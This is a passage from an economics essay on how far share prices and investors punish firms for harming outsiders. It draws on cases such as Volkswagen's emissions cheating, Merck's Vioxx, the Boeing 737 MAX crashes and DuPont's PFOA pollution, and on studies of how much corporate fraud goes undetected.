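Taken literally, those averages give a negative reputational loss. This is probably partly because some cases first reached the newspapers at settlement, when investors may already have allowed for the cost. Without those cases, reputation accounted for about 20% of the fall in share value, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Karpoff and Lott had earlier attributed more than 90% of the loss from fraud to reputation. Firms that later paid larger fines or damages lost more on the day of the news, but the type of environmental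 harm made no difference.

Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, found a similar result in 73 incidents at electric power and oil companies between 1970 and 1992. They looked for losses beyond the direct costs in cases that created ill will but did not affect the firm's products or its contracts with workers and suppliers. Overall, the share-price reaction was insignificant. Publication bias is unlikely to explain such findings, because it favors large effects.

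Recent data on violations, which separate reputational losses from penalties, still show no significant reputational loss on average, although investors might care more about pollution now than they did in the 1980s. Flammer (2013) found that the negative reaction to news of environmentally harmful behavior had grown over time, and attributed the change to rising public pressure on companies. But environmental law also became stricter, so share prices may have fallen further because investors expected bigger penalties. In the recent data, share prices fall by less than they did before 2000. Penalties have risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the firms that pay them.

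Social media could make it easier for outsiders to put pressure on companies. Nicolas, Desroziers and colleagues analyzed 114 million tweets about the large US companies in the S&P 100, posted between 2016 and 2022. They looked for surges of angry posts that did not coincide with earnings reports or news of an incident. According to Mirova's summary of the study, abnormal returns averaged −0.29% on the day of such a surge, mostly when the anger was about social issues or how the company was run. For the $80 billion company in the earlier examples, that is about $230 million, a small part of a normal day's movement in its market value.

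Some misconduct toward outsiders may even please shareholders. *The Value of Names*, a study of how markets react to corporate controversies, cites evidence that revelations of foreign bribery can raise a firm's value.

### Volkswagen and General Motors

Two car scandals seem to be exceptions to this rule. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests. Worldwide, about 11 million of its cars had the software. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, which harms anyone who breathes the air, customer or not. General Motors (GM) had sold cars with ignition switches that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The defect was eventually linked to 124 deaths,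 and GM had known about the faulty part for more than a decade.

*Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?* (Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen, 2018) reports that GM's shares fell 1.8% in the week after news of a federal investigation in April 2014, while Volkswagen's fell 50% in the week after the announcement of its emissions violations. The Volkswagen figure is too high, since closing prices in Frankfurt fell by about a third that week. Even so, Volkswagen's shares fell far more than GM's, which is the opposite of what we would expect if investors punished only harm to customers.

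Volkswagen's case is less of an exception than it looks, because the company deceived its customers as well as polluting the air. Many had bought a "clean diesel" because they believed it was clean, and they now owned cars that fewer people wanted. Ater and Yoseph found in *The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market* that used sales of the affected cars in Israel fell by 18% and their resale prices by 6%.

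The distrust spread to cars without the software. Che, Katayama and Lee (2019), in *Willingness to Pay for Brand Reputation*, studied eBay auctions of used Volkswagens that complied with the emissions rules. Final bids fell by 14% for diesel cars and 9% for gasoline ones, which suggests that buyers had lost faith in the brand. The simple theory overlooks that people who learned Volkswagen had cheated a regulator wondered what else it had lied about. Some also came to doubt German engineering in general. Economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann found that the scandal reduced US sales of BMW and Mercedes-Benz cars and lowered those companies' share prices.

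However, damage to the brand does not explain most of the fall in Volkswagen's shares. The company was worth a little under €80 billion before the announcement, so a fall of a third cost its shareholders about €25 billion. Volkswagen later spent more than €30 billion on fines, settlements and repairs, which exceeds the entire loss and leaves none of it to attribute to reputation. This comparison is crude because investors could not have known the final bill in the first week, but it puts Volkswagen close to the usual pattern for polluters, whose market value falls by roughly what the authorities are likely to collect.

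Volkswagen's bill was unusually large, and compensation for customers was a large part of the reason. Of a $14.7 billion US settlement in 2016, about $10 billion was for owners of the cars. Auto Remarketing's *Study shows VW diesel owners to be compensated ‘handsomely’* reported that the cars had lost an average of $2,017 in value, while owners would receive between $5,100 and $10,000 each. The remaining $4.7 billion was for reducing pollution and promoting cleaner vehicles, and the settlement paid people nothing for having breathed the exhaust.

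GM is harder to reconcile with the rule. Its victims were its own customers, who could have stopped buying from it, yet its US sales rose in 2014. One likely reason is that the switches were in older small cars, several of which GM had stopped making, so a person shopping for a new pickup truck had little reason to feel threatened. Trading partners punish a firm when they expect it to harm them, and the deaths of earlier customers do not necessarily create that expectation.

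The size of the measured fall also depends on the date chosen. GM had begun recalling the cars in February 2014, so by April investors already knew about the defect. The harm looked smaller then because GM had acknowledged 13 deaths, not 124. GM had also gone through bankruptcy in 2009, and the court order that created the new company seemed to protect it from many claims over older cars. For both reasons, investors could reasonably have expected the defect to cost GM a modest amount.

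### How the news describes the misconduct

Carberry and colleagues looked for more general reasons why investors punish some firms and not others. They searched newspapers for acts of misconduct by listed companies in the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium from 1995 to 2005 and analyzed 345 of them, including bribery, price fixing, pollution and accounting fraud. The average abnormal return was −1.41% over five days. They then read every article that the main newspapers published on the first day of coverage and tested which details were associated with a larger fall in the share price.

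Share prices fell about 3 percentage points further when the misconduct had happened in the firm's home country, and about 3 points further when the articles estimated its size or cost. They fell about 5 points further when the story broke during a formal investigation rather than at the verdict. The number of words printed made no consistent difference.

The largest effect came from the press blaming the company as a whole, which made the fall 16 percentage points larger for a firm with no independent directors. The effect weakened as the proportion of independent directors rose, and it was no longer statistically significant above about 40%, perhaps because investors trusted such boards to fix the problem. An effect of 16 points is implausibly large when the average fall is 1.4%, so the direction of these results is more credible than their size.

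The findings help explain how Volkswagen's share price reacted. A regulator formally accused the company, and the articles could include the number of cars involved. The findings are much less help in explaining the reaction of GM's shares. GM also faced a formal investigation, in its home country, over a defect that had demonstrably killed people, so by these criteria its shares should have fallen a long way.

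Carberry and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Volkswagen had a reputation for environmental responsibility and GM had no comparable reputation to lose. The evidence is mixed. Flammer found that share prices fell less after environmentally harmful events at companies with strong environmental records, as though a good record protected them. A good record may help a firm that has an accident and hurt one that turns out to have faked its record, but two car companies are too few to test this.

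### Investors who own a piece of everything

A large pension fund or index fund owns shares in thousands of companies, so when one of them harms outsiders, some of those outsiders may be other companies in the fund's portfolio. Writers on corporate governance call such investors universal owners and argue that they have a financial reason to object to harms that are not reflected in the share price of the firm that causes them.

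Suppose a company saves $100 million by dumping waste that does $300 million of damage. An investor who owns 1% of every listed company gains $1 million from the saving. If $200 million of the damage lands on other listed companies, such as hotels and food producers along the coast, the investor also loses $2 million and would be better off if the dumping stopped. More generally, if the firm gains G from an action that does damage D, and a fraction s of the damage lands on other companies in the portfolio, a universal owner loses money whenever

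sD > G.

Here s must exceed one third for an investor to want the dumping to stop. An investor who owns shares only in the polluter has an s of zero and wants it to continue.

The argument's arithmetic is correct, and the argument is strongest for very widespread damage, such as climate change or a banking crisis, which few companies can escape. It is weaker when the damage falls on people or businesses outside the investor's portfolio. If the dumping mainly harms self-employed fishermen and the health of local families, perhaps only $60 million of the damage reaches listed companies. The investor then loses $0.6 million, gains $1 million and has no financial reason to object, even though the total damage is still three times what the dumping saves.

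Even an investor who loses money from the harm has only weak means of stopping it. Most shareholder proposals in the United States are advisory, so managers can ignore a vote that goes against them. Campaigning also costs money, and other investors share the benefit. In the first version of the example, stopping the dumping would save the investor with a 1% stake $1 million. If the campaign costs $2 million, that investor is better off letting someone else run it, and so is every other investor with a stake of that size.

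A universal owner's loss doesn't show up in the polluter's share price either, because the price reflects what the polluter will pay its own shareholders, including the $100 million it saves by dumping. If universal owners sold their shares in protest, an investor with no stake in the coast could buy them and collect the same payments. Universal owners can change the price more reliably by changing what the company does. If investors expected the dumping to end, the polluter's value would fall by the $100 million it could no longer save, whether the damage to everyone else was $300 million or $3 billion.

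## How much investors detect before a harm becomes public

A share price can reflect the likely cost of a hidden harm only once investors have some idea that the firm will have to pay. How early they get that idea depends on where the evidence is. Some evidence stays inside the firm, such as a false ledger or an unpublished laboratory result. Other evidence is public but builds up slowly or is hard to interpret, and investors have to work out how it will affect profits years from now. Investors uncover some of the secrets kept inside firms, probably well under half, and mostly in company accounts. When the evidence is public but builds up slowly, research suggests that investors pay little attention to effects more than about five years ahead.

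### Betting against a firm with a secret

An investor who suspects a hidden problem can profit by selling the firm's shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and later buying the same number to return to the lender. Suppose the $80 billion company's shares trade at $100 and drop to $93.75 when a newspaper reveals its $5 billion problem. An investor who had shorted a million shares at $100 makes $6.25 million, less costs.

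A short seller pays the lender of the shares a yearly fee, which is usually below 1% for a large company but can exceed 20% when many people want to borrow the same few shares. If the short seller also buys an index fund to offset a general rise in the market, the fee is the main cost of waiting. The trade then breaks even if the news arrives after d/f years, where d is the percentage fall in the share price and f is the yearly percentage fee. For a fall of 6.25%, that is a little over six years at a fee of 1% and less than four months at 20%.

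Shorting a share too early is usually a bigger risk than the fee for borrowing it, because the price keeps moving for other reasons. Random daily moves of 2% add up to about 32% over a trading year, so a short seller who hopes to make 6% could easily be down 30% first. Lenders demand more collateral as the price rises. A short seller who runs out of money has to buy the shares back at a loss, perhaps months before events prove them right. Some short sellers try to shorten the wait by publishing what they have found.

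Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* studied 266 firms that had threatened short sellers, taken action against them, or accused them of lying or breaking the law. Over the following year, those firms' shares trailed the market by about 2% a month. The short sellers were right on average, but the overpricing took many months to disappear, as we would expect if the shares were hard to short.

Short sellers often bet against firms committing accounting fraud well before the fraud becomes public. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, examined short interest, the number of a firm's shares that investors have sold short, at firms that had misrepresented their accounts. Short interest beyond the normal level rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and it rose most in the severe cases. Heavier short selling was associated with faster discovery,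 and it kept the share price less inflated until then.

Some investors detected the fraud before it became public, but this did not lower the share price very much. Firms that the SEC pursued for this kind of misconduct still lost around a quarter of their value, on average, on the day the first news came out. Until then, the price had mostly reflected the beliefs of investors who had not detected the fraud.

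### Who uncovers fraud

Short sellers are one of many groups that expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) used roughly 800 news articles per case to trace how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. In about 30% of the cases, the firm exposed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152 cases.

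| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as health or energy agencies | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |

Short sellers rarely identify themselves, so Dyck and colleagues credited them with detecting a fraud whenever short interest rose far above its usual range in the three months before the fraud became public. Even by this generous measure, short sellers detected about one fraud in seven. Shareholders, who had the most money at stake, detected almost none.

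Employees are good at detecting fraud because they come across the evidence at work, whereas a short seller has to search through published accounts. But employees have little to gain from exposing it. Insider trading law generally bars them from betting against their own company, and 82% of those who came forward under their own names said they had been fired, pushed out or given substantially different duties. Employees expose a larger share of frauds when they can be paid for doing so. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

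The people with the best information about a firm usually can't trade on it, which leaves other investors to guess. The same problem would arise with a harmful product, such as a dangerous drug or a faulty part. An engineer who knows about the faulty part can tell a journalist or a regulator, though they would probably suffer personally for it, and the share price reflects what they know only after that.

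### How much fraud nobody finds

These figures cover only detected frauds. To estimate how many stay hidden, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company whose enormous fraud came to light in late 2001. Andersen's other clients, about a fifth of large US listed companies, had to find new auditors. Those auditors had strong reason to examine the books closely, as did journalists and short sellers looking for another Enron.

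The estimate rests on two assumptions. Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than anyone else's, and the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at those clients. The share of fraud that people detect in normal times is then simple to calculate:

detection rate = (rate of exposed fraud at other firms) / (rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients).

Dyck and colleagues counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their largest set of cases is restatements, in which a firm corrects its published accounts, excluding clerical errors. Based on the reported totals, 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) restated their accounts, compared with 117 of the 2,404 other firms (4.9%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.34. The same calculation for frauds that auditors detected gives 0.29, but there were only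 21 of them. Combining the two measures gives the best estimate of the detection rate, 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

Two-thirds of fraud therefore goes undetected in normal times. The scrutiny of former Andersen clients almost certainly missed some fraud, in which case the true detection rate is even lower. Broader measures gave higher detection rates, 0.47 for all securities fraud and 0.52 for cases the SEC pursued, but they include cases that new auditors were less likely to expose, such as hidden price-fixing.

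The first assumption is easier to attack. If Andersen had been a lax auditor with crooked clients, those clients would have produced more scandals regardless of scrutiny, and the calculation would overstate how much fraud usually stays hidden. Dyck and colleagues tested this in several ways. Between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients looked no more suspicious than other firms on eight measures of fraud. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, restatements and SEC cases were about as common in both groups. These comparisons cannot rule out every difference between the groups, but they make a large one unlikely.

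Accounting fraud should be among the easier secrets to uncover, since the law requires an outside auditor to inspect the books every year. No comparable experiment exists for harmful products, and most of them have no equivalent of an auditor.

### Public facts that take years to matter

An efficient market should reflect public facts at once, however far off their consequences are. Births are a good test because anyone can look up how many there were, and they affect demand many years later. A baby boom this year means more demand for school buses in about six years and for nursing homes in about eighty. If investors use the number of births straight away, share prices will already have adjusted, so the number should not predict abnormal returns later.

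DellaVigna and Pollet (2007), in *Demographics and Industry Returns*, tested this on 48 US industries from 1939 to 2003. They forecast the size of each age group from births and death rates, then used household surveys to estimate how much people of each age spend on goods such as toys, beer and life insurance. They combined the two to forecast demand for each industry, using only information available at the time.

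Expected growth in demand over the next five years did not predict returns, so investors had apparently allowed for it. But each extra percentage point of expected yearly growth five to ten years ahead predicted an abnormal return 5 to 10 percentage points higher over the coming year. A portfolio that bought the industries with the best long-term prospects and shorted those with the worst earned about 6% a year after adjusting for risk.

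In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, investors forecast carefully for a limited number of years and use a rule of thumb for everything later. A limit of about five years fits the data and matches the longest period for which stock analysts publish earnings forecasts. When a demand shift that was six years away comes within the limit, investors notice it and the price moves.

At a discount rate of 8%, the earlier example of a $10 billion cost with a 30% chance of falling due in year 15 should reduce the company's value today by $0.95 billion. In the same model, investors who look five years ahead ignore the cost for ten years, then reduce the company's value by about $2 billion when it is five years away. That drop might happen over several months and without any news, which would leave an event study with no date to test.

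The evidence for a five-year limit is suggestive at best. Populations change so slowly that 65 years of data contain only a few demographic swings, and the result is only marginally significant after controlling for conditions common to all industries in a given year. DellaVigna and Pollet also accept that the returns could be a reward for some risk they failed to measure. Alternatively, fund managers may know about the distant future but be judged on results that come sooner.

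### Drought and food companies

Hong, Li and Xu (2019), in *Climate risks and market efficiency*, ran a similar test on a harmful trend, worsening drought. They used a standard drought index, with records going back to the early 1900s, to estimate whether each of 31 countries was becoming drier or wetter. Every year from 1985 to 2014, they ranked the countries by that trend and compared how food companies in the worst fifth and the best fifth fared afterwards.

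Over the following three years, food companies' profits fell by 0.46% of assets in the countries with the worst drought trends and rose by 0.61% in those with the best. Investors could have predicted this, but food shares in the drying countries still earned 0.56 percentage points a month less than those in the countries with the best trends, or about 7% a year. Other industries showed no significant gap, which makes it less likely that the drying countries were generally bad places to invest.

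The gap in returns has a t-statistic of 2.03, barely past the conventional threshold. The size of the gap also depends on the method. Hong, Li and Xu (2016), in *Climate Risks and Market Efficiency*, an earlier version of the study, measured recent prolonged drought instead of the long-run trend and found a gap of 9.2% a year. Hong and colleagues urge caution because the sample has only 31 countries, and Wang, a conference discussant, raised the same problem in *Climate Risks and Market Efficiency*. *The effects of drought on stock prices*, a later study of 15 Chinese industries, found that the effect of drought changed direction with investors' mood, which simple neglect would not easily explain.

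Some traders price in slow changes in the climate. Weather derivatives are contracts that pay out according to measurements such as temperature. According to *Climate-Contingent Finance* (2022), Schlenker and Taylor found in 2019 that the prices of these contracts had followed the warming trend roughly as climate models projected. Because the payouts depend directly on temperature, a trader who ignores the trend soon loses money. A food company's shares depend on the weather only through harvests, prices and management, so an investor who misjudges a drought may never find out.

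### Merck and Vioxx

Investors had both kinds of evidence about Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999. Results released in 2000 from a trial called VIGOR showed that patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and other cardiovascular problems than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck's researchers argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was protective or Vioxx was dangerous.

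In September 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Merck that its promotion of Vioxx played down the risk and presented the naproxen theory as though it were established. The law firm Taft (2023) reports that Merck's shares fell 6.6% between September 20, when the FDA published the letter, and September 25. The S&P 500 rose by almost 3% over those days, so the abnormal loss was probably closer to 9%, though this estimate is rough because markets had only just reopened after the September 11 attacks. The shares recovered within a month, according to CBS News' *Why Merck Will Win Its Vioxx Supreme Court Case*.

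In October 2003, a Harvard study linked Vioxx to heart attacks. By the second quarter of 2004, sales were down 18%. The Vindicator's *ARTHRITIS DRUG Merck recalls Vioxx; stock price plunges* attributed the drop partly to worries about safety. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. The shares fell 27% that day, by $12.07 to $33 (KFF Health News, *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*). CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004) put the loss at $25 billion, and AP's *Court says Vioxx lawsuit can proceed* (2010) put it at $28 billion.

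So after four years of public warnings, the share price still didn't reflect most of the loss. But the fall that day was also much larger than what Merck later paid. It agreed in 2007 to settle most of the injury claims for $4.85 billion, and later paid about $950 million to US authorities and $830 million to shareholders, around $6.6 billion in total. Merck also lost the profit from future Vioxx sales. If the drug had kept selling $2.5 billion a year for nine more years, and half of that had been profit, the profit would have been worth about $8 billion in 2004. Together, the payments and the lost profit come to a little over half of the fall. Investors may also have expected Merck to lose customers for its other drugs, and some analysts feared a legal bill well above $10 billion. Investors seem to have underestimated the danger before the withdrawal, then overestimated how much it would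 cost Merck.

Merck argued in court that its shareholders had sued too late because the warnings of 2001 should have alerted them. The shareholders' lawyer, Sean Coffey, told Pharmaceutical Processing World that they had no reason to suspect Merck of lying before late October 2003. The Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2010. Each side argued for the date that suited it. The dispute was also about when investors could have suspected deception, which is a narrower question than when they could have suspected that the drug was unsafe.

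### Boeing between two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing's shares fell 6.6% that day, reducing the company's value by roughly $13 billion. The typical fall after a crash caused by pilot error is 1.7%, so investors evidently thought something might be wrong with the aircraft.

The main facts were public within about two weeks of the Lion Air crash. Boeing and US regulators had warned airlines that a faulty sensor could cause this type of plane to push its own nose down repeatedly, and newspapers had reported that pilots had never been told about the software responsible. Yet Boeing's shares recovered and reached a record of about $441 on March 1, 2019. On March 8 they closed at about $423, up 18% since the day before the crash, while the S&P 500 had risen 3%.

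Two days later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Boeing's shares fell 11% over the next two trading days, a loss of about $27 billion in market value, as regulators around the world grounded the plane. By January 2020 the company estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion.

Investors may have heeded the warning even if Boeing's share price didn't show it. Boeing also reported record revenue in January 2019, and the price reflected that news along with any discount for the risk of another crash. The discount would have been small. If investors thought there was a 5% chance of a second crash that would cost shareholders $28 billion, they should have valued Boeing $1.4 billion lower, or about 0.6% of its market value.

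Investors also lacked an important piece of evidence. An internal analysis by US regulators in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. Congress made the analysis public a year later. An investor who had seen it at the time might have put the chance of a crash in the next few months at one in ten. That would have lowered a fair share price by only a little over 1%, so a small price change can correctly reflect a grave danger to passengers.

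### Telling a mistake from bad luck

Defenders of efficient markets argue that Merck's share price before it withdrew Vioxx in 2004 could have been right, even if it looks foolish in hindsight. Suppose investors had seen a one-in-five chance of a withdrawal, at a total cost to shareholders of $34 billion. They would have valued Merck at $6.8 billion less than if the drug were certainly safe. A withdrawal would then have cost shareholders another $27 billion, which is about what happened. If the drug had instead proved safe, the shares would have gained $6.8 billion. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss and the gain average to zero, so the price would have been right.

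Looking only at disasters leaves out the warnings that turned out to be wrong. Pfizer's shares also fell sharply when its painkiller Celebrex, a close relative of Vioxx, came under similar suspicion. A large trial in 2016 found that at moderate doses Celebrex was no more dangerous to the heart than two older painkillers. *Nonlinear price dynamics of S&P 100 stocks* (2019) summarizes Fama's related 1998 argument that the market is efficient if investors overreact about as often as they underreact and nobody can tell in advance which they are doing.

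A fair test would include every company that received a comparable safety warning, even those whose products turned out to be fine, and measure abnormal returns from the day after each warning. An average near zero would mean investors had judged the risk about right, and a negative average would mean they had underreacted. The studies of births and droughts use this design, and both found evidence of underreaction.

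Testing whether shares stay overpriced after a warning requires many companies, because the noise in a single share's yearly return is 32%. If investors typically left shares 5% too high, a researcher would need more than 300 independent cases like Merck and Boeing to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

If a share price already reflects a fact, it should not move when someone repeats that fact, so repeated news can be used to test what investors have noticed. In May 1998, a front-page newspaper story more than quadrupled the share price of the biotechnology company EntreMed in one day, although the journal *Nature* had published the underlying research five months earlier. A similar fall after a newspaper retold a published safety study would be good evidence that investors had overlooked the study.

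### Which harms investors find early

Short sellers' expected gains largely explain which secrets come out. A short seller who is 50% sure of a fraud that would cut the share price by 38% can expect to gain 19%, enough to cover a borrowing fee of 1% a year for nineteen years or 20% a year for almost one. One who is 30% sure of a product harm that would cut the price by 2% can expect to gain 0.6%, which would cover a 1% fee for about seven months. That trade is worth making only if the news is imminent, and the gain would hardly pay for the research.

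Accounting fraud is also easier to detect because it leaves records that an outsider can compare with the firm's cash and its competitors' results, and because many employees have to take part or look away. Even so, most of it seems to go undetected. Investors are much less likely to find a harm that only a few specialists know about, that shows up only in users' health or savings, and that would cost the firm little for a decade.

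Vioxx fell in between. Heart attacks are common enough for researchers to count, and the decisive evidence came from a trial Merck was running to test the drug for another use. Without that trial, investors would have had to rely on studies of patients' records, which are easier to dispute. They have even less information when a company keeps the medical evidence to itself, as DuPont did for years with a chemical used to make Teflon.

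## How delay and limited liability can make a known harm profitable

In 1984 DuPont's managers learned that a toxic chemical from one of their factories had reached local drinking water. They kept using it and decided against equipment that would have cut the pollution cheaply. DuPont later agreed to pay more than $1 billion over the pollution. But Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, calculate from the company's internal documents that the managers probably made the more profitable choice. Investors who knew about the pollution would therefore have had no financial reason to object.

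### The deterrence condition

A firm that serves only its shareholders will prevent a harm when

C < p(L + R).

C is the cost of prevention, p is the probability that outsiders detect the harm and make the firm pay, and L and R are the legal and reputational losses that would follow. All the amounts are present values. Rearranging the condition gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (L + R).

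If managers put the chance of detection below p*, prevention costs shareholders more than it saves them.

The damage to the victims, D, does not appear in the condition. Society gains from preventing a certain harm whenever C is less than D, so a firm can profit from a harm that society would want it to prevent when

p(L + R) < C < D.

Delay widens this range because it reduces the present value of L. Limited liability widens it by capping what the firm can pay.

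### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont used the chemical PFOA, which it called C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The plant released PFOA into the Ohio River, the air and unmarked landfills. By the early 1960s the company's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s DuPont knew that PFOA did not break down in the environment and that it built up in human blood.

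In 1981, DuPont's PFOA supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored seven babies whose mothers had worked with PFOA and found eye and nostril defects in two. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor the neighbors. In 1984 it sent employees to collect tap water around the plant, and some of the samples contained PFOA.

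That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and build an incinerator to reduce the emissions, or keep using it without one. They understood that the legal and medical departments wanted to stop. They chose to continue without an incinerator, and DuPont later doubled its emissions.

Shapira and Zingales estimate what was at stake, in 1984 dollars.

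| | Present value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Health costs to people near the plant | At least $369 million |
| DuPont's later legal payments | About $100 million |
| Incinerator | $18.8 million |

According to a memo from the meeting, the incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. If the running cost lasts forever and the discount rate is 5.6% after inflation, the present value of the total cost is $18.8 million.

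The health estimate covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and the six diseases that a panel of scientists later linked to PFOA. It excludes environmental damage. Most of the estimated harm appears to come from kidney cancer, so the total depends heavily on the assumption of 21 extra cases a year. But the incinerator's benefits to society would have exceeded its cost even if it had prevented only about 5% of the estimated harm.

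For shareholders, the comparison depends on the legal payments. DuPont's commitments in 2005 came to about $474 million. They consisted of $107 million to settle a class action over drinking water, about $350 million for a health study and medical monitoring, and $16.5 million to settle charges that it had withheld information from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2017 it paid another $670 million to settle some 3,500 personal lawsuits. Shapira and Zingales discount these sums at 9.8%, the rate on short-term government debt in 1984, because the size of a legal bill has little to do with the state of the economy:

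474 / 1.098²¹ ≈ 67 and 670 / 1.098³³ ≈ 31.

The total is about $97 million, which Shapira and Zingales round to $100 million. With no reputational loss, the break-even probability of detection is 18.8/100, or about 19%. If the actual probability was lower, DuPont's shareholders were better off without the incinerator. Stopping altogether would have lost shareholders money even if detection was certain, because the profits were about eleven times the legal payments.

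Shapira and Zingales sum up the effect of delay by saying that $1 billion in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. At a discount rate of 9.8%, it was worth about $46 million. The legal payments as a whole lost less of their value because DuPont made about two-fifths of them in 2005.

### How much the break-even probability can change

DuPont's legal bills continued after 2017. DuPont (2023) announced that it and two related companies, Chemours and Corteva, would pay $1.185 billion to public water systems across the United States to settle claims over PFAS, the large family of persistent "forever chemicals" that includes PFOA. The settlement was bigger than all the earlier payments combined, but discounted over 39 years, it was worth about $31 million in 1984 dollars.

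The three companies have since agreed to pay $875 million to New Jersey and $455 million to North Carolina. The cost is lower than these totals because the companies can spread the payments over 25 years in New Jersey and 15 years in North Carolina. DuPont (2025) valued the New Jersey payments at about $500 million, and DuPont (2026) valued the North Carolina payments at $355 million. In June 2026 Chemours accepted a federal settlement costing more than $450 million, according to the Justice Department's *Chemours Agrees to $450M Landmark Settlement Agreement for Releases of PFAS*. The settlement includes an estimated $60 million for pollution controls at the West Virginia plant, 42 years after DuPont decided against the incinerator.

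The table shows how these settlements and other changes affect the break-even probability. Amounts are in millions of 1984 dollars.

| Change to the calculation | Cost of incinerator | Legal and reputational losses | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 97 | 19% |
| Add the 2023 settlement | 18.8 | 128 | 15% |
| Add all the settlements from 2023 to 2026 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| Lower the discount rate to 7.2% | 34 | 178 | 19% |
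| Raise the discount rate to 13.5% | 12 | 43 | 27% |
| Add a reputational loss equal to the original legal payments | 18.8 | 194 | 10% |
| Assume the incinerator prevents only half the original legal payments | 18.8 | 49 | 39% |

The rows with later settlements overstate how much the incinerator would have saved. Those settlements cover many chemicals and places, including contamination from firefighting foam, and an incinerator in West Virginia would have prevented little of what they cover. But the bills may keep growing. ASDWA's *Dupont, Chemours, and Corteva Agree to Pay Nearly $1.2 Billion* (2023) notes that the water settlement left out personal injury claims.

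A lower discount rate makes little difference because it raises the present value of both the incinerator's running costs and the legal payments. If DuPont had needed the incinerator only until 2013, when it stopped using PFOA, the break-even probability would have been about 16% at the original rate and 11% at the lower one. A higher rate could also be justified, because a long-term rate suits payments far in the future better than a short-term one, and ten-year government debt paid 13.5% in May 1984.

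The last row of the table may be the most realistic. DuPont had been releasing PFOA since 1951, and by 1984 much of it was already in the ground and in people's blood. An incinerator built that year could not have prevented claims over that pollution, so the case for building it is weaker than Shapira and Zingales suggest.

A large enough reputational loss could reverse the result. With a 6% chance of detection, the incinerator would have paid for itself only if detection also caused DuPont a reputational loss of about $200 million in 1984 dollars, equivalent to about $1.45 billion in 2005. A loss of that size seems unlikely, because studies of environmental violations find no significant reputational loss on average.

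A much larger legal bill is plausible. Bloomberg Government's *DuPont, Chemours, Corteva to Pay $1.19 Billion in PFAS Pact* links to a report that 3M had reached its own PFAS agreement for at least $10 billion. Adding $10 billion in 2023 to DuPont's original payments would reduce the break-even probability of detection to about 5%. The conclusion that pollution was profitable therefore depends on how unlikely detection was.

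### Why detection looked unlikely

Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont had to pay only because of a series of coincidences:

- The farmers who first sued, after their cattle died, found a capable lawyer through a family connection. Robert Bilott normally defended chemical companies, so he knew how to search their files, and his firm's salary supported him through almost twenty years of litigation.
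- DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails about PFOA without realizing that a court could make the company hand them over.
- West Virginia's highest court had just decided that people exposed to a toxic substance could claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Most states did not allow such claims.
- Bilott's team spent $70 million of the class action settlement on health research. They offered residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, and about 65,000 people took part. This produced the evidence behind the $670 million settlement.

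If each of these events had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four was only about 6%, far below the 19% break-even.

But that is the probability of detection by only one route. Another lawyer might have taken the case, another state might have allowed it, or an employee might have gone to the press. If there were five independent routes with a 6% chance each, the overall chance of detection was about 27%, enough to make the incinerator worthwhile. In a 2017 summary of their work, Shapira and Zingales pointed to 3M's escape from heavy liability as further evidence that the odds were low. The later settlement removes that support, though plaintiffs in one case against 3M relied largely on evidence from the DuPont lawsuits.

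Better evidence comes from a partial amnesty that the EPA offered in 1991 to chemical companies that reported risks late. Companies submitted about 11,000 reports, four times as many as the agency had received in the previous fifteen years. They had evidently been withholding a lot of information that the agency had not found.

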